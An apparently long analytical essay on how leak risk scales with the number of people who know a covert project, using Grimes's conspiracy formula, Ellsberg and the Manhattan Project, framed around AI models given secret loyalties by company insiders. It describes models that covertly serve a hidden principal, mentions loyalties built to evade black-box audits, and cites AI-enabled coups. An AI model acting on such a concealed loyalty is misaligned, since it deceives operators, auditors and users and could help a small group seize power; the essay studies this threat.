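# Historical Evidence on How Many People Can Keep a Covert Project Secret

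## What counts as keeping a secret, and how leaks are measured

A covert project is one whose members hide it or its purpose from people who would object or interfere. Governments, companies and cartels have run such projects, and people who study secrecy have long asked how the chance of exposure depends on the number who know. The same question now arises about artificial intelligence, such as whether someone would talk if a few insiders at an AI company changed whom its model serves.

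Such a change is usually called a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the "principal", without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the same group's summary of the paper, also requires that someone caused the loyalty on purpose, which excludes accidental bias. The worry is largely political. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists hard-to-detect secret loyalties among the ways a small group could use AI to seize power.

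Nobody has many such cases to count, so most of the evidence has to come from older secrets. Comparing these secrets requires fixed terms, because writers often use "people involved" and "people who knew" for the same group.

### Participants, knowers and leaks

A participant is anyone whose work serves the covert project, whether or not they know its purpose. A knower is a person who understands enough of the secret to reveal it in a damaging way. A project can have far more participants than knowers. Suppose a manufacturer sells an office printer that secretly keeps a copy of every page and sends it to the customer's competitors. Ten thousand people design, assemble, ship, sell and repair the printer, and all of them are participants because the scheme needs printers in offices. Only fifty know about the copies and could reveal the scheme. They are a few executives, the engineers who wrote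 the hidden code and the staff who read the copied pages. A repair technician who works out what the extra memory is for becomes the fifty-first knower, even though nobody told her.

Researchers often use staff totals in place of the number of people who knew a secret, because staff totals are easier to find. For example, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used 30,000 for PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency. That is the agency's whole staff, and Grimes acknowledged that far fewer would have known about the programme.

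A leak is a disclosure by a knower, deliberate or careless, to someone not meant to know. Outside discovery is detection by someone nobody in the project told, such as an auditor, a tester, a rival or a journalist. If a customer's network administrator notices the printer sending data at night, that is outside discovery, regardless of how discreet the fifty people in the project were. Exposure is the point at which the public knows the secret and widely believes it. An engineer who tells her husband has leaked the secret. If he then tells a newspaper editor who dismisses him as a crank, the secret has been disclosed twice but not exposed.

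### Secret about what, and from whom

The members of a project can hide that it exists, what it is for, or how it works. In the printer case, anyone can buy the product, and only its second purpose and the method are secret. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010), a law review article on government secrets, uses differences like these to place secrets on a scale from shallow to deep. A secret is deep when a small group of similarly placed officials conceals even the fact that it is concealing something. It is shallow when outsiders know that someone is withholding information from them and can make some estimate of its content. American "black" programmes, where the government classifies the existence and purpose of the work, lie towards the deep end. Outsiders can pool their guesses and demand answers about a shallow secret, but they don't look for a deep one because they don't know it exists.

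Where a secret falls on the scale can depend on how it is described. In Pozen's example of the atomic bomb, everyone in wartime America could assume that the government was developing weapons, but he supposes that hardly anyone could have anticipated a nuclear one. The bomb programme therefore looks like a shallow secret when described as weapons development and a deep one when described as the development of a nuclear weapon. The depth of a secret loyalty would also depend on the description, because the public knows that the company trains a model and roughly what the model is for, but has no notice of the principal the model is loyal to.

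The likelihood of a leak also depends on the audience, though the available numbers are poor. *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an appendix to an early-1990s manual on US security classification, used publicly reported spy cases from the preceding decades to estimate that a cleared person has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of deliberately passing secrets to a hostile government. Counting every leak in Washington as a deliberate disclosure would raise the figure to roughly 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. People with clearances may therefore be ten to a hundred times more likely to leak to the public than to a rival state. The appendix left press leaks out of its calculations, partly because the government punishes so few leakers that some of the leaks may have had unofficial approval.

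These estimates come with a warning that they could be wrong by a factor of ten. They also cover no stated period, and the spying figure can include only spies who were discovered. The gap between the two audiences is still plausible, because a spy who wants to keep spying has good reason to keep the material out of the newspapers. A secret can therefore reach a rival state years before it reaches the public. For a secret loyalty, the people who matter are mostly the public, regulators and the company's own board, so the higher range is the better guide.

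### The simplest model

Let N be the number of knowers and t the number of years the secret has to last. Let p be the per-person leak rate, the probability that a given knower reveals the secret in a given year. Let d be the outside discovery rate, which, when small, is close to the probability that an outsider discovers the secret in a given year.

One knower stays silent for one year with probability 1 − p. For the secret to survive, N people must each do this t times over, and the probabilities multiply. Outsiders must also fail to find it for t years, which at a constant rate d has probability e^(−dt), where e is about 2.718. Hence:

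chance of staying secret = (1 − p)^(Nt) × e^(−dt)

If the printer scheme has to last five years, with 50 knowers, p = 0.001 and d = 0.02, the knowers accumulate 250 person-years. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.999 to the power 250, or about 0.78, and the chance that no outsider discovers the scheme is e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. The product is 0.70, so the scheme has a 30% chance of coming out within five years. With all 10,000 participants in place of the 50 knowers, the formula gives ten leaks a year, the first after about five weeks on average, and the chance of lasting five years is practically zero. Confusing participants with knowers therefore makes schemes of this kind look impossible.

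Cutting the number of knowers from 50 to 5 raises the chance that a secret lasts five years from 0.70 to 0.88. Cutting it further cannot raise the chance above 0.90, because the risk from outsiders, d, stays the same. In a very small group, more of the risk therefore comes from outsiders than from knowers talking.

The answer is also very sensitive to p. The example's value of 0.001 is the top of the classification appendix's range, generously read as an annual rate. If p were 1 in 100,000, the probability that all fifty knowers would stay silent for five years would be 99.75%. Nobody has measured p well enough to choose between these values. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Secrecy*, a guide for people who handle unpublished software flaws, says that the real probability of a leak in any given case is hard to measure but grows with the number of parties.

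### What the model assumes

The multiplication is valid only if knowers act independently. But knowers talk to each other, and strangers overhear them. N people can form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, a number that grows roughly as the square of N. Steele (1989), in *Management Science*, proposed a model in which the likelihood of disclosure rises in this way, and the classification appendix applies the same square law to careless conversation between colleagues. A thousand knowers in one community can form 499,500 pairs. Dividing them into ten isolated groups of a hundred leaves only 49,500, so the risk from loose talk falls by about nine-tenths. The square law must stop holding at some size, since nobody on a project of 10,000 chats with more than a few hundred colleagues. The appendix suggests capping N at about 100 for this purpose.

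People's decisions about whether to leak can also be linked in ways that help the conspirators. People who share an employer, a background and a fear of prison may all keep quiet for the same reasons, in which case the fiftieth person to learn the secret adds much less risk than the first.

Assuming a constant p is a further simplification, and probably a worse one. Some people are more likely to leak than others. Pozen imagines a CIA assassination plot known only to the agency's leadership and the White House, and argues that admitting a handful of Justice Department lawyers could change the outcome dramatically, because their job is to enforce the law. Group size may matter as well. The Noisy Channel's *The Secret May Be to Keep Fewer Secrets* (2010), a blog post on leaks from companies, ran a similar calculation with a fixed p and got a 2% chance of a leak among 90 people and just under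 20% among 900. It added that p is likely to be higher in larger organisations, where many people have less of a stake in success. Another reason to expect a higher p in large groups is that leakers are safer there. According to the classification appendix, the Justice Department will probably not investigate a leak when it learns that several hundred people had access to the document, because there are too many suspects.

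The rates may also change over time. Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* argues that intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more now come out much sooner. Its leading evidence is the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which held records on 22 million government employees and family members. The breach is better evidence about d than about p, because outsiders stole the records.

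Finally, the formula treats one leak as enough to expose a secret. The appendix's own equation for careless disclosure multiplies the number of people who know the secret by the number of messages each sends, the chance that a message contains something secret by mistake, and the chance that a reviewer misses the error. It then multiplies by the number of copies, the chance that an unauthorised person gets one, and the chance that this person passes it to an adversary. Several of these factors are small, so most slips never reach an adversary. Exposure also requires the public to believe what leaked. Strictly, then, the formula gives the chance that nothing leaks at all, and a secret can survive many leaks.

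### Three views, and the facts that divide them

One view is that secrets fail as more people know them, because the chance that nobody leaks falls exponentially with the number of people, N. Even if each person's chance of leaking, p, is tiny, a leak becomes likely in a large enough group. A second view is that large organisations can keep secrets for years, because p is far lower among selected and committed people than outsiders suppose. A third view is that organisation matters more than headcount, because whoever runs the project can influence p by choosing and rewarding people, and can limit N through compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work so that each participant learns only what their own task requires.

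Each view is consistent with the formula if its own values are used, so the disagreement is about facts, including whether people who know of wrongdoing report it. The 1 in 100,000 figure describes people betraying a government they had sworn to serve. Someone who knows about a fraud is in a different position, because they may be legally required to speak up and may lose their career if they do.

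Estimates of p based on known cases tend to be too high because they leave out schemes that nobody ever discovered, an error called selection bias. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security and AI, observes that the ablest insiders may never be detected, and that organisations underestimate insider activity because they treat a lack of evidence as a sign that none is happening. The warning is fair, but on its own it could support any number of hidden schemes, so it needs an independent estimate of how many there are.

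Whether insiders can hide an alteration inside a product is a question about d. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges covert AI work harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes of the past, because data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. But outsiders use a model with a secret loyalty every day and can test it, unlike a hidden laboratory. How much that helps is uncertain, because Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already build proof-of-concept loyalties that evade black-box auditing, which looks only at a model's inputs and outputs.

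The remaining dispute is over whether disclosure stops anything. The formula counts a leak as a failure of secrecy even if it comes after the scheme has achieved its aim or nobody with power acts on it, though such a leak may do the conspirators little harm. Pozen allows for this in his account of state secrets by making timing one of the four things that determine a secret's depth. He would still call the assassination plot a deep secret if the public learned of it immediately after the killing.

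## The view that secrets fail as more people know them

People have long doubted that a large group can keep a secret. Machiavelli thought it miraculous when many men kept a conspiracy hidden for long, and Benjamin Franklin joked that three people may keep a secret if two of them are dead. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) quotes both and argues that they were right, using a formula from Grimes's 2016 paper in *PLOS ONE*. The 2016 paper is still the most developed case for treating the number of people who know a secret as the deciding factor in whether it lasts.

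Grimes wrote the 2016 paper to answer people who believe, for example, that NASA faked the Moon landings or that drug companies are hiding a cure for cancer. He supposed that each conspiracy existed, rather than disputing the evidence piece by piece. He then estimated how many people it would need and how soon one of them would give it away. Nothing in the calculation is specific to Moon landings, so it should apply to any covert project.

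### Deriving the formula

Grimes assumes that the conspirators generally want to keep the secret and that a leak from any one of them would expose it. He leaves out discovery by outsiders, an omission that favours the conspirators. In the terms used so far, his N is the number of people who know the secret, his p is the per-person leak rate, and d is zero.

As in the simple model above, N independent knowers all stay silent for a year with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak in the year, which Grimes writes as φ, is the remainder:

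φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The next step uses the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare, independent events such as cars arriving at a traffic light. If the average number of events in some period is λ, the chance of exactly x events is

λ^x × e^(−λ) / x!

Grimes takes φ as the average number of leaks in a year, so over t years λ = tφ. The secret survives only if x = 0. Since λ^0 and 0! both equal 1, the chance of survival is e^(−tφ), and the chance of failure, L, is

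L = 1 − e^(−tφ) = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

where exp(y) is another way of writing e^y. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, a philosopher's critique of the argument, goes through the same steps. For 1,000 knowers with p at 4 in a million, φ is about 0.004, and the chance of failure within ten years is about 4%.

### Where "four in a million" comes from

Everything now depends on p. Grimes estimated it from three secrets that came out, using the time each one lasted and a deliberately generous count of the people involved. He assumed that by the time of exposure the chance of failure had reached at least one half. Setting L to 0.5 makes tφ equal to ln 2, or about 0.693, and solving for p gives

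p = 1 − (1 − ln 2/t)^(1/N)

PRISM had run for about six years when Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed it in 2013. Dividing 0.693 by 6 gives a 0.1155 chance of a leak each year, so the chance that all 30,000 staff would stay silent for a year was 0.8845. The 30,000th root of 0.8845 is each person's chance of staying silent for a year, which leaves each person a 4.09 in a million chance of leaking.

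In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed syphilis in African-American men without properly treating them. Grimes counted the secret as lasting from 1947, when penicillin was known to work and the doctors withheld it, to 1972, when Peter Buxtun's disclosure drew public attention. He could not find historical staff numbers, so he used 6,700, a recent count of officers in the whole service.

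His third case is the FBI's forensic laboratory, whose staff used unsound methods in criminal cases. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked there, sent his superiors hundreds of letters about the problem from 1992, and it became public in 1998. Grimes counted 500 forensic staff, although only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal.

| Case | People counted | Years | p per year | Largest group with a 5% risk over five years |
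|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million | 2,521 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million | 2,457 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 42 |

The last column gives the result of Grimes's formula for each value of p. Grimes used only the lowest value, from PRISM, in his later calculations, as the best case for conspirators. The FBI value is 60 times higher, so a group of 42 people at that value runs the same risk as a group of 2,521 at the PRISM value.

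Grimes's estimates are not true lower bounds, although he calls them that. Even if p is the same for every secret, half of all secrets come out before their chance of exposure reaches one half. If PRISM happened to come out when its chance of exposure was only 10%, p would be about 0.6 in a million, a seventh of the figure he used. A single exposure after six years is compatible with either value.

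The Tuskegee start date is also disputed. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the study deceived its subjects from the start in 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years, not 25. Hagen adds that when the study became unethical is irrelevant to how long people kept quiet about it. He is right, and the correction changes the result slightly. Over 40 years the Tuskegee value drops to 2.6 in a million, which is below PRISM's and would raise the five-year limit to about 3,950 people. Tuskegee is an odd test of secrecy anyway, because the researchers published their findings in medical journals while the study was running.

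### Results for large groups

The five-year limit is the easiest of Grimes's results to reproduce. A 5% chance of failure over five years means that e^(−5φ) = 0.95, so the yearly risk φ is 0.01026. If each person has a yearly risk of 4.09 in a million, 2,521 people together reach that level. (Grimes's table has 2,531, but his text and formula both give 2,521.) The limit is roughly inversely proportional to the time the secret has to last, so it falls to 1,257 people for ten years, 251 for fifty and 125 for a century.

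For the supposed conspiracies, he calculated how long it would take for the chance of exposure to reach 95%. He put the size of the Moon-landing conspiracy at 411,000, NASA's peak employment in 1965. With that many people, φ is 0.814, and the chance that the secret is still safe, e^(−0.814t), falls to 0.05 after 3.68 years.

| Supposed conspiracy | People counted | Years to 95% (Grimes) | Years to 95% with φ replaced by Np |
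|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed cancer cure, eight drug companies | 714,000 | 3.17 | 1.03 |
| Faked Moon landing | 411,000 | 3.68 | 1.78 |
| Climate fraud, including scientific bodies | 405,000 | 3.70 | 1.81 |
| Climate fraud, published climate scientists only | 29,083 | 26.77 | 25.2 |
| Vaccine cover-up, two public health bodies | 22,000 | 34.78 | 33.3 |

The argument is most convincing for groups of this size, because even very large errors in p would not change the conclusion. NASA landed people on the Moon 57 years ago. If 411,000 people had known the landing was fake, the chance of exposure by now would be about 95% even if p were one-thirtieth of Grimes's best case.

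The argument is much less convincing for a group of a few thousand. Grimes writes in his abstract that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable. Yet with his own value of p, the risk of exposure for 1,000 people passes 5% only after twelve and a half years, and they have an even chance of keeping the secret for about 170 years. Conspirators who would accept only a 5% risk might call that untenable, but many would consider those odds very good.

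Hagen makes a similar argument from the Tuskegee study. If 6,700 people kept a secret for 40 years, he argues, nobody can dismiss a theory just because it requires several thousand people to have stayed silent that long. The precedent damages Grimes's formula less than Hagen thinks, because the formula gives a group of that size about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years. But those odds also mean that such a silence would be unremarkable by Grimes's own numbers.

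### Two mistakes in the mathematics

The last column of the table above corrects an oddity in the formula by replacing φ with the product Np, which can exceed 1. φ is the probability of at least one leak in a year, so it cannot exceed 1, but Grimes uses it as the average number of leaks in a year, which can. A million knowers with p at 4 in a million should produce about four leaks a year, but the formula caps the number at one. As a result, the time to a 95% chance of exposure can never fall below 3.0 years, however many people know, which is why his largest conspiracies all seem to last between three and four years.

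The ceiling also depends on the unit of time. In the 2021 paper, Grimes worked in weeks, dividing the yearly p of 4 in a million by 52 to get a weekly p of 7.69 in a hundred million. He estimated that a COVID-19 conspiracy among drug companies with 886,640 employees would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 45 weeks. Under the yearly version of the formula, the same people with the same tendency to talk would take just over three years to reach that chance.

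In his other results from that paper, secrets fail sooner when more people know them. Public health bodies alone, with 52,765 staff, would take 740 weeks to reach 95%. Adding the growing number of researchers who published on the virus cut this to 97 weeks. Telecoms companies hiding a link between the virus and 5G masts would need more than two million people to stay silent, and the secret would last 20 weeks.

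The ceiling makes large conspiracies look safer than they are, so it does not weaken Grimes's conclusion. It makes almost no difference for groups of a few thousand or fewer.

Grimes made a more embarrassing mistake with groups that shrink. Some secrets, such as who took part in an assassination, need no upkeep, and the people who know them gradually die. Grimes modelled this by letting N fall over time, but he multiplied the current yearly risk by the whole period t, as though the group had always been that small. His calculated chance of exposure therefore rose and then fell. For 5,000 conspirators whose number halves every ten years, with p at 5 in a million, it peaked at 12% after 14 years.

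A cumulative chance cannot decline, because a secret that has come out stays out. Three days after publication a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed this out on the journal's website and compared the curves to dead patients who spring back to life if you wait. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) followed in March. It adds up the risk year by year:

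L = 1 − exp(−∫φ(s) ds), with s running from 0 to t

With this version, the chance in the example climbs to about 30% and levels off. The correction also changed the figure for one-off events: a conspiracy of about 1,328 people, with an average age of 40, would pass a 5% chance of exposure within ten years. The original paper had given about 650 people, with no time limit. The main results stand because Grimes had assumed a constant number of conspirators for them.

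Franklin's joke describes a way to lower the risk, but Grimes doubts that conspirators could use it. Killing each other would itself be a conspiracy, and he expects it would panic the survivors and so raise p.

The error led to a wider argument in the journal's comments. Martin Robbins complained that without the faulty part the paper was only a textbook probability curve, with a value of p taken from three examples, one of them more than 50 times higher than the others. Richard Tol thought three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, replied that science often applies old mathematics to new questions and that three estimates of p were better than none. Bauch has a point about the novelty, and the poor data hardly matter for the Moon landing, but the critics are right about groups of 50 or 500, where the poor data matter a great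 deal.

### Staff are not knowers

If only one in 30 of the NSA's staff knew about PRISM, then 1,000 people, not 30,000, kept the secret for six years. In that case p rises about thirtyfold, to 1.2 in 10,000, and the five-year limit falls from 2,521 people to 84.

Grimes chose the high headcount on purpose. A larger N in the calibration gives a smaller p, which makes later conspiracies look safer, so he calls the estimate conservative. But he also counts whole organisations when he applies the formula, and there a larger N makes a conspiracy look more likely to fail. Because the formula depends almost entirely on the product of N and p, the two exaggerations cancel out if the same share of staff know the secret in both cases. For example, if 84 of an organisation's 2,521 staff know, the formula gives a 5% risk of exposure over five years whether one uses the staff count with the low p or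 the knower count with the high p.

They do not cancel if the second secret is more tightly held than the first. Hagen suspects that a faked Moon landing might have needed only a few hundred people who knew. If there were 300 of them, the PRISM value of p gives a 7% chance of exposure over 57 years. The chance is 87% if p is recalculated on the assumption that only one in 30 of the people counted for PRISM knew the secret. Applying the formula to a small core of knowers therefore requires a p measured on knowers too, and Grimes's paper does not provide one.

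Grimes accepts that only people who know enough about the deception should count towards N, but argues that in science this includes nearly everyone. If a few researchers falsified climate data, others working with the data would notice, so the fraud could survive only if most of the field joined in. In 2021 he made the same argument about compartmentalisation, which he thinks fails completely in medical science because researchers check each other's claims.

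This is a reasonable argument about some frauds, but it concerns discovery by outsiders. Grimes's formula has no term for that, so he adds the scientists who would notice the false data to the number of conspirators. The risk of outside discovery may also be the best reason to believe in the Moon landing. As Hagen notes, astronomers in the Soviet Union tracked the flight, and some observers would have had a strong interest in exposing a fake. A few hostile experts with telescopes provide stronger evidence than hundreds of thousands of NASA employees, most of whom had no way of knowing what happened on the Moon.

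The reply also works better for some of Grimes's examples than for others. Hagen imagines that a team at one drug company finds a cure for cancer and the management suppresses it. Grimes counts all 714,000 people who work at eight drug companies, but it is hard to see why staff at the other seven would have to know, since other scientists can't check a result that nobody publishes.

### What the formula implies for a small group

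If secrets become more fragile as more people know them, a secret known to few people should be safe. With p at 4.09 in a million, a secret known to ten people would take more than 1,200 years to reach a 5% risk of exposure. Ross calculates that a secret known to 100 people would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% risk, and would have only a 4% chance of exposure within a century.

These numbers should not be read as forecasts, because Grimes picked the lowest p he could justify. He was arguing against very large conspiracies, and a p chosen to favor secrecy among 400,000 people is far too low for a group of ten. He expects the true p to be much higher for most conspiracies and notes that even relatively small ones, such as Watergate, were exposed quickly. If fifty people had known about Watergate, his best-case p would have given them a 1 in 5,000 chance of exposure each year.

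Other choices from the same paper give very different answers. With the FBI value of p, ten people reach a 5% risk in 21 years. If only the 28 hair analysts are counted as knowing the secret in the FBI case, p rises to about 1 in 230 and the time falls to about fourteen months. Some of those analysts may have believed in their methods and so had no secret to tell, which would push p higher still. The estimate for a group of ten therefore ranges from about a year to more than a millennium, depending on which scandal is used to calculate p and who is counted as having known. This makes the formula close to useless for a small group, such as one that had secretly changed whom an AI model serves.

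Grimes thinks that when conspiracies stay secret, it is probably because few people know about them, not because each of those people is unusually discreet. This is plausible and fits the headcount view well, but he cannot test it with his data. All three of his cases involved large institutions, and he had no independent count of how many people knew in any of them.

### What three exposed cases can show

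Grimes concedes that selection bias might make his p too high, but argues that his other choices favoured conspirators so much that the true value is probably higher anyway. Ross thinks PRISM is not enough evidence for this. Using its p as a minimum for every other large conspiracy assumes that none was more discreet, yet other conspirators may have threatened worse punishments or chosen their members more carefully. Ross also thinks that adding more exposed conspiracies would not help, because secrets that stay hidden may have features that exposed ones lack.

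The cases fit the model badly in another way. Dentith (2019), in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, argues that none of the three disclosures came from a conspirator. Whitehurst exposed misconduct he had taken no part in, Buxtun was a worried official elsewhere in the health service, and Snowden discovered the surveillance and then blew the whistle on it. Hagen replies that all three were insiders at the institutions involved. The definitions used here support Hagen, since a knower need not approve of the secret or have helped to make it. But Dentith's objection shows that N should include everyone in a position to find out, a number that Hagen considers too vague to measure.

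PRISM raises a further difficulty, because earlier disclosures about the NSA had achieved little. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the telephone company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress took an interest, but not much happened. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information and faced heavy-handed efforts to silence them. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded where they had not because he brought proof.

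These people disclosed related surveillance, not PRISM itself, so their disclosures do not show that PRISM leaked early. They do show that Grimes's p is the rate of leaks that lead to exposure, which is lower than the rate at which people talk. Four in a million is hard to believe as the yearly chance that an employee says something they shouldn't, but easier to believe as the chance that one takes enough documents to convince the public.

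Ross also objects to the assumption that leaks are independent. Someone who has kept a secret for twenty years is more likely than a newcomer to keep it for another year, and conspirators can threaten each other into silence. The first effect would make the yearly risk of a leak fall as a secret ages, even if the same number of people know it, because the least discreet people talk early, if they talk at all, and those who remain can live with keeping the secret. If so, Grimes's formula underestimates the risk of a leak in new conspiracies and overestimates it in old ones.

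### The argument without the numbers

Well before Grimes expressed the idea as a formula, philosophers were debating whether large conspiracies must leak. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* traces the debate back to Karl Popper, who thought that few conspiracies succeed because few things turn out as anyone intended. But Popper was writing about plans going wrong, which can happen without anyone revealing the secret.

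Keeley (1999) argued in *Of Conspiracy Theories* that bureaucracies contain "too many people with too many different agendas to be easily controlled", so anyone who thinks they could keep an explosive secret for long has misunderstood them. His example was the theory that agents of the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had a part in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. He found it impossible to believe that every agent stationed there would have stayed silent, because guilt or self-interest would have led at least one of them to tell the press or, failing that, a lover or relative.

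Hagen replies that Keeley is only reporting what he finds hard to believe. Hagen also doubts that the rest of us would hear about it if an agent had confided in a lover. The lover might tell no one, or the story might become one more rumour. Keeley is probably right that someone would talk, and Hagen is right that telling a lover is far from exposing the project. Hagen's point makes the headcount argument weaker than it first appears.

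Keeley did not think size alone could settle whether a conspiracy theory is true. In *Of Conspiracy Theories* he concluded that no method can separate the good theories from the bad ones before looking at the evidence. Ross reads him as making a claim about what people have reason to believe, rather than the stronger claim that every large conspiracy would have come out by now. Ross also points out that direct evidence can outweigh a low prior probability. Someone who sees their lottery numbers drawn on television should believe they have won, even though winning was far less likely than continued secrecy in any of the cases Grimes considers.

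Other philosophers deny that conspiracies normally leak. Dentith (2016), in *Treating Conspiracy Theories Seriously*, reports Lee Basham's view that conspiring is an everyday activity that comes naturally to a social species good at coordination and deception. Even if this is true, most everyday conspiracies presumably involve only a few people, so they are poor evidence about large ones. Basham's other argument, which Hagen quotes, is more relevant to group size. It is that the people behind a highly placed conspiracy are likely to be practised at controlling information and discrediting anyone who talks. If so, adding a senior member might even make the secret safer.

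Dentith and Orr (2018), in *Secrecy and Conspiracy*, question the link between size and failure more generally. They argue that a large conspiracy can hold together inside one hierarchy, because the people at the top control everyone below them, while a small one that spans several organisations may be harder to manage. They accept that size matters somewhat, since larger conspiracies usually involve more varied people. Even Hagen, a sharp critic of Grimes, agrees that a larger group is more prone to exposure, all else being equal.

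Like the formula, the philosophers' argument does not work well against theories about small groups. Ross gives several examples of theories that need only a few conspirators, including one in which a few senior CIA officers plot to kill President Kennedy. The number of people who might talk is no objection to such a theory. Keeley's answer to this problem is that the supposed conspiracy has to grow. Each time an investigation finds nothing, a believer has to suppose that the investigators are in on it too, until so many people know the secret that someone is bound to talk.

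Ross answers that conspirators can mislead investigators without recruiting them. In the Kennedy example, one former CIA director on the official commission could have steered the others towards the wrong conclusion. So Keeley's reply works only against secrets that a competent investigator could not miss. If the evidence is hard to find or easy to fake, the group can stay at five or ten people even when the investigators are honest, and its size gives little reason to expect that the secret will come out.

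## The view that large organisations can keep secrets for years

Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, spent years working with American military secrets. In his memoir, *Secrets* (2002), he writes that the great majority of secrets never leak to the American public, and that the executive branch can keep even very important ones for decades while thousands of insiders know them. He rejects the common saying that nobody can keep a secret in Washington, and thinks it helps the secret-keepers by flattering journalists into believing that they hear about everything important.

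Ellsberg accepts that a secret gets harder to keep as more people know it. But he disagrees with Grimes about how much this matters inside a government, where officials need discretion to do their jobs and can lose their careers for talking. In the terms of the simple model, he thinks p, the chance that any one person leaks, is extremely low among these officials.

Ellsberg's best example concerns nuclear weapons. While working for RAND, a research institute that advised the Pentagon, he learned that President Eisenhower had authorised senior commanders to launch nuclear attacks on their own in some circumstances, such as when they lost contact with Washington. This contradicted the government's public statements. Even McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, did not know until Ellsberg briefed him in early 1961. Kennedy and Johnson continued the arrangement, and Johnson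 falsely implied the opposite during the 1964 election campaign.

Another of Ellsberg's examples is weaker. In late 1961 a secret intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles at four, down from 120 in the June estimate. The United States had forty. Ellsberg writes that he and others effectively kept the new estimate from Congress, the press and the public. But in October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that American nuclear forces were much stronger than the Soviet Union's, so the public could have learned the conclusion without the figures.

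Ellsberg also describes the work that went into keeping secrets. In August 1964 he became special assistant to John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence. One morning they learned that an American spy drone had crashed in China, shortly before the defence secretary was due to meet the press. McNaughton gave himself and Ellsberg ten minutes to write six alternative lies, then came back for four more. The secretary took Ellsberg's suggestion and said "no comment" instead. Ellsberg sometimes worried that a cover story was too flimsy to last, but he was nearly always wrong. When he let a senior official outside the Pentagon find out about a restricted series of cables, McNaughton's office stopped receiving them, and McNaughton had to read them on a clipboard in the secretary's office.

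Ellsberg's testimony is useful because he could see secrets that stayed secret, whereas Grimes had only ones that came out. But Ellsberg did not count them, and "most secrets" are easy to keep. On his second day in the job, he found two stacks of paper on Vietnam, each taller than he was. Virtually all of it was classified, and he was soon throwing secret documents away without a second thought. Most of this material never leaks because nobody would want to read it. A better test is a single large secret that many people would have liked to know.

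### Half a million workers, far fewer knowers

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example. The wartime director of censorship called it the "best-kept single secret of the war", according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. Some 130,000 people were supposedly in on the secret.

That figure understates how many people worked on the Manhattan Project and greatly overstates how many knew the secret. Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear secrecy, took the numbers in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* from a once-secret personnel report. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but high turnover made the total much larger. Construction crews turned over at 20% a month at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, and 17% at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee. Wellerstein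 estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250.

Many Manhattan Project workers left unhappy. Workers complained about the living conditions, and managers fired more than 40% of those who left the operating jobs at Oak Ridge. Disgruntled former employees are normally a serious danger to a secret, but these had very little to reveal. The Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*, an article on why people joined, notes that the vast majority of workers did not know what the project was for. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked at his job interview what he would be doing and was told only that the work was secret.

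Nobody counted the people who did know. *Life* magazine guessed in August 1945 that a few dozen people had understood the whole project and that perhaps a thousand more had known it involved atoms. Those figures are probably too low, because scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, discussed their work fairly freely with each other. But Los Alamos had a couple of thousand contract employees at most, and Wellerstein writes that most of the town's residents did not know the final goal. A range of 1,000 to 5,000 people seems reasonable, which is at most about 1% of the participants.

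The Manhattan Project therefore shows that a few thousand people can keep a secret from the public for three years, which is much less surprising than half a million people keeping one. Even Grimes's formula, with his best-case p, gives only a 6% risk of exposure over that time if 5,000 people know the secret.

### Fifteen hundred leaks

Information about the Manhattan Project leaked often. Security officers handled more than 1,500 cases in which it reached people who were not supposed to have it, along with about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. They also took corrective action over more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling classified material. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Aftergood, 2014) reports these figures from the Manhattan District History, the army's internal account, after the US Department of Energy declassified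 its volume on security.

Most of the 1,500 cases seem to have been accidents. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, which they said was less than the power of God. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

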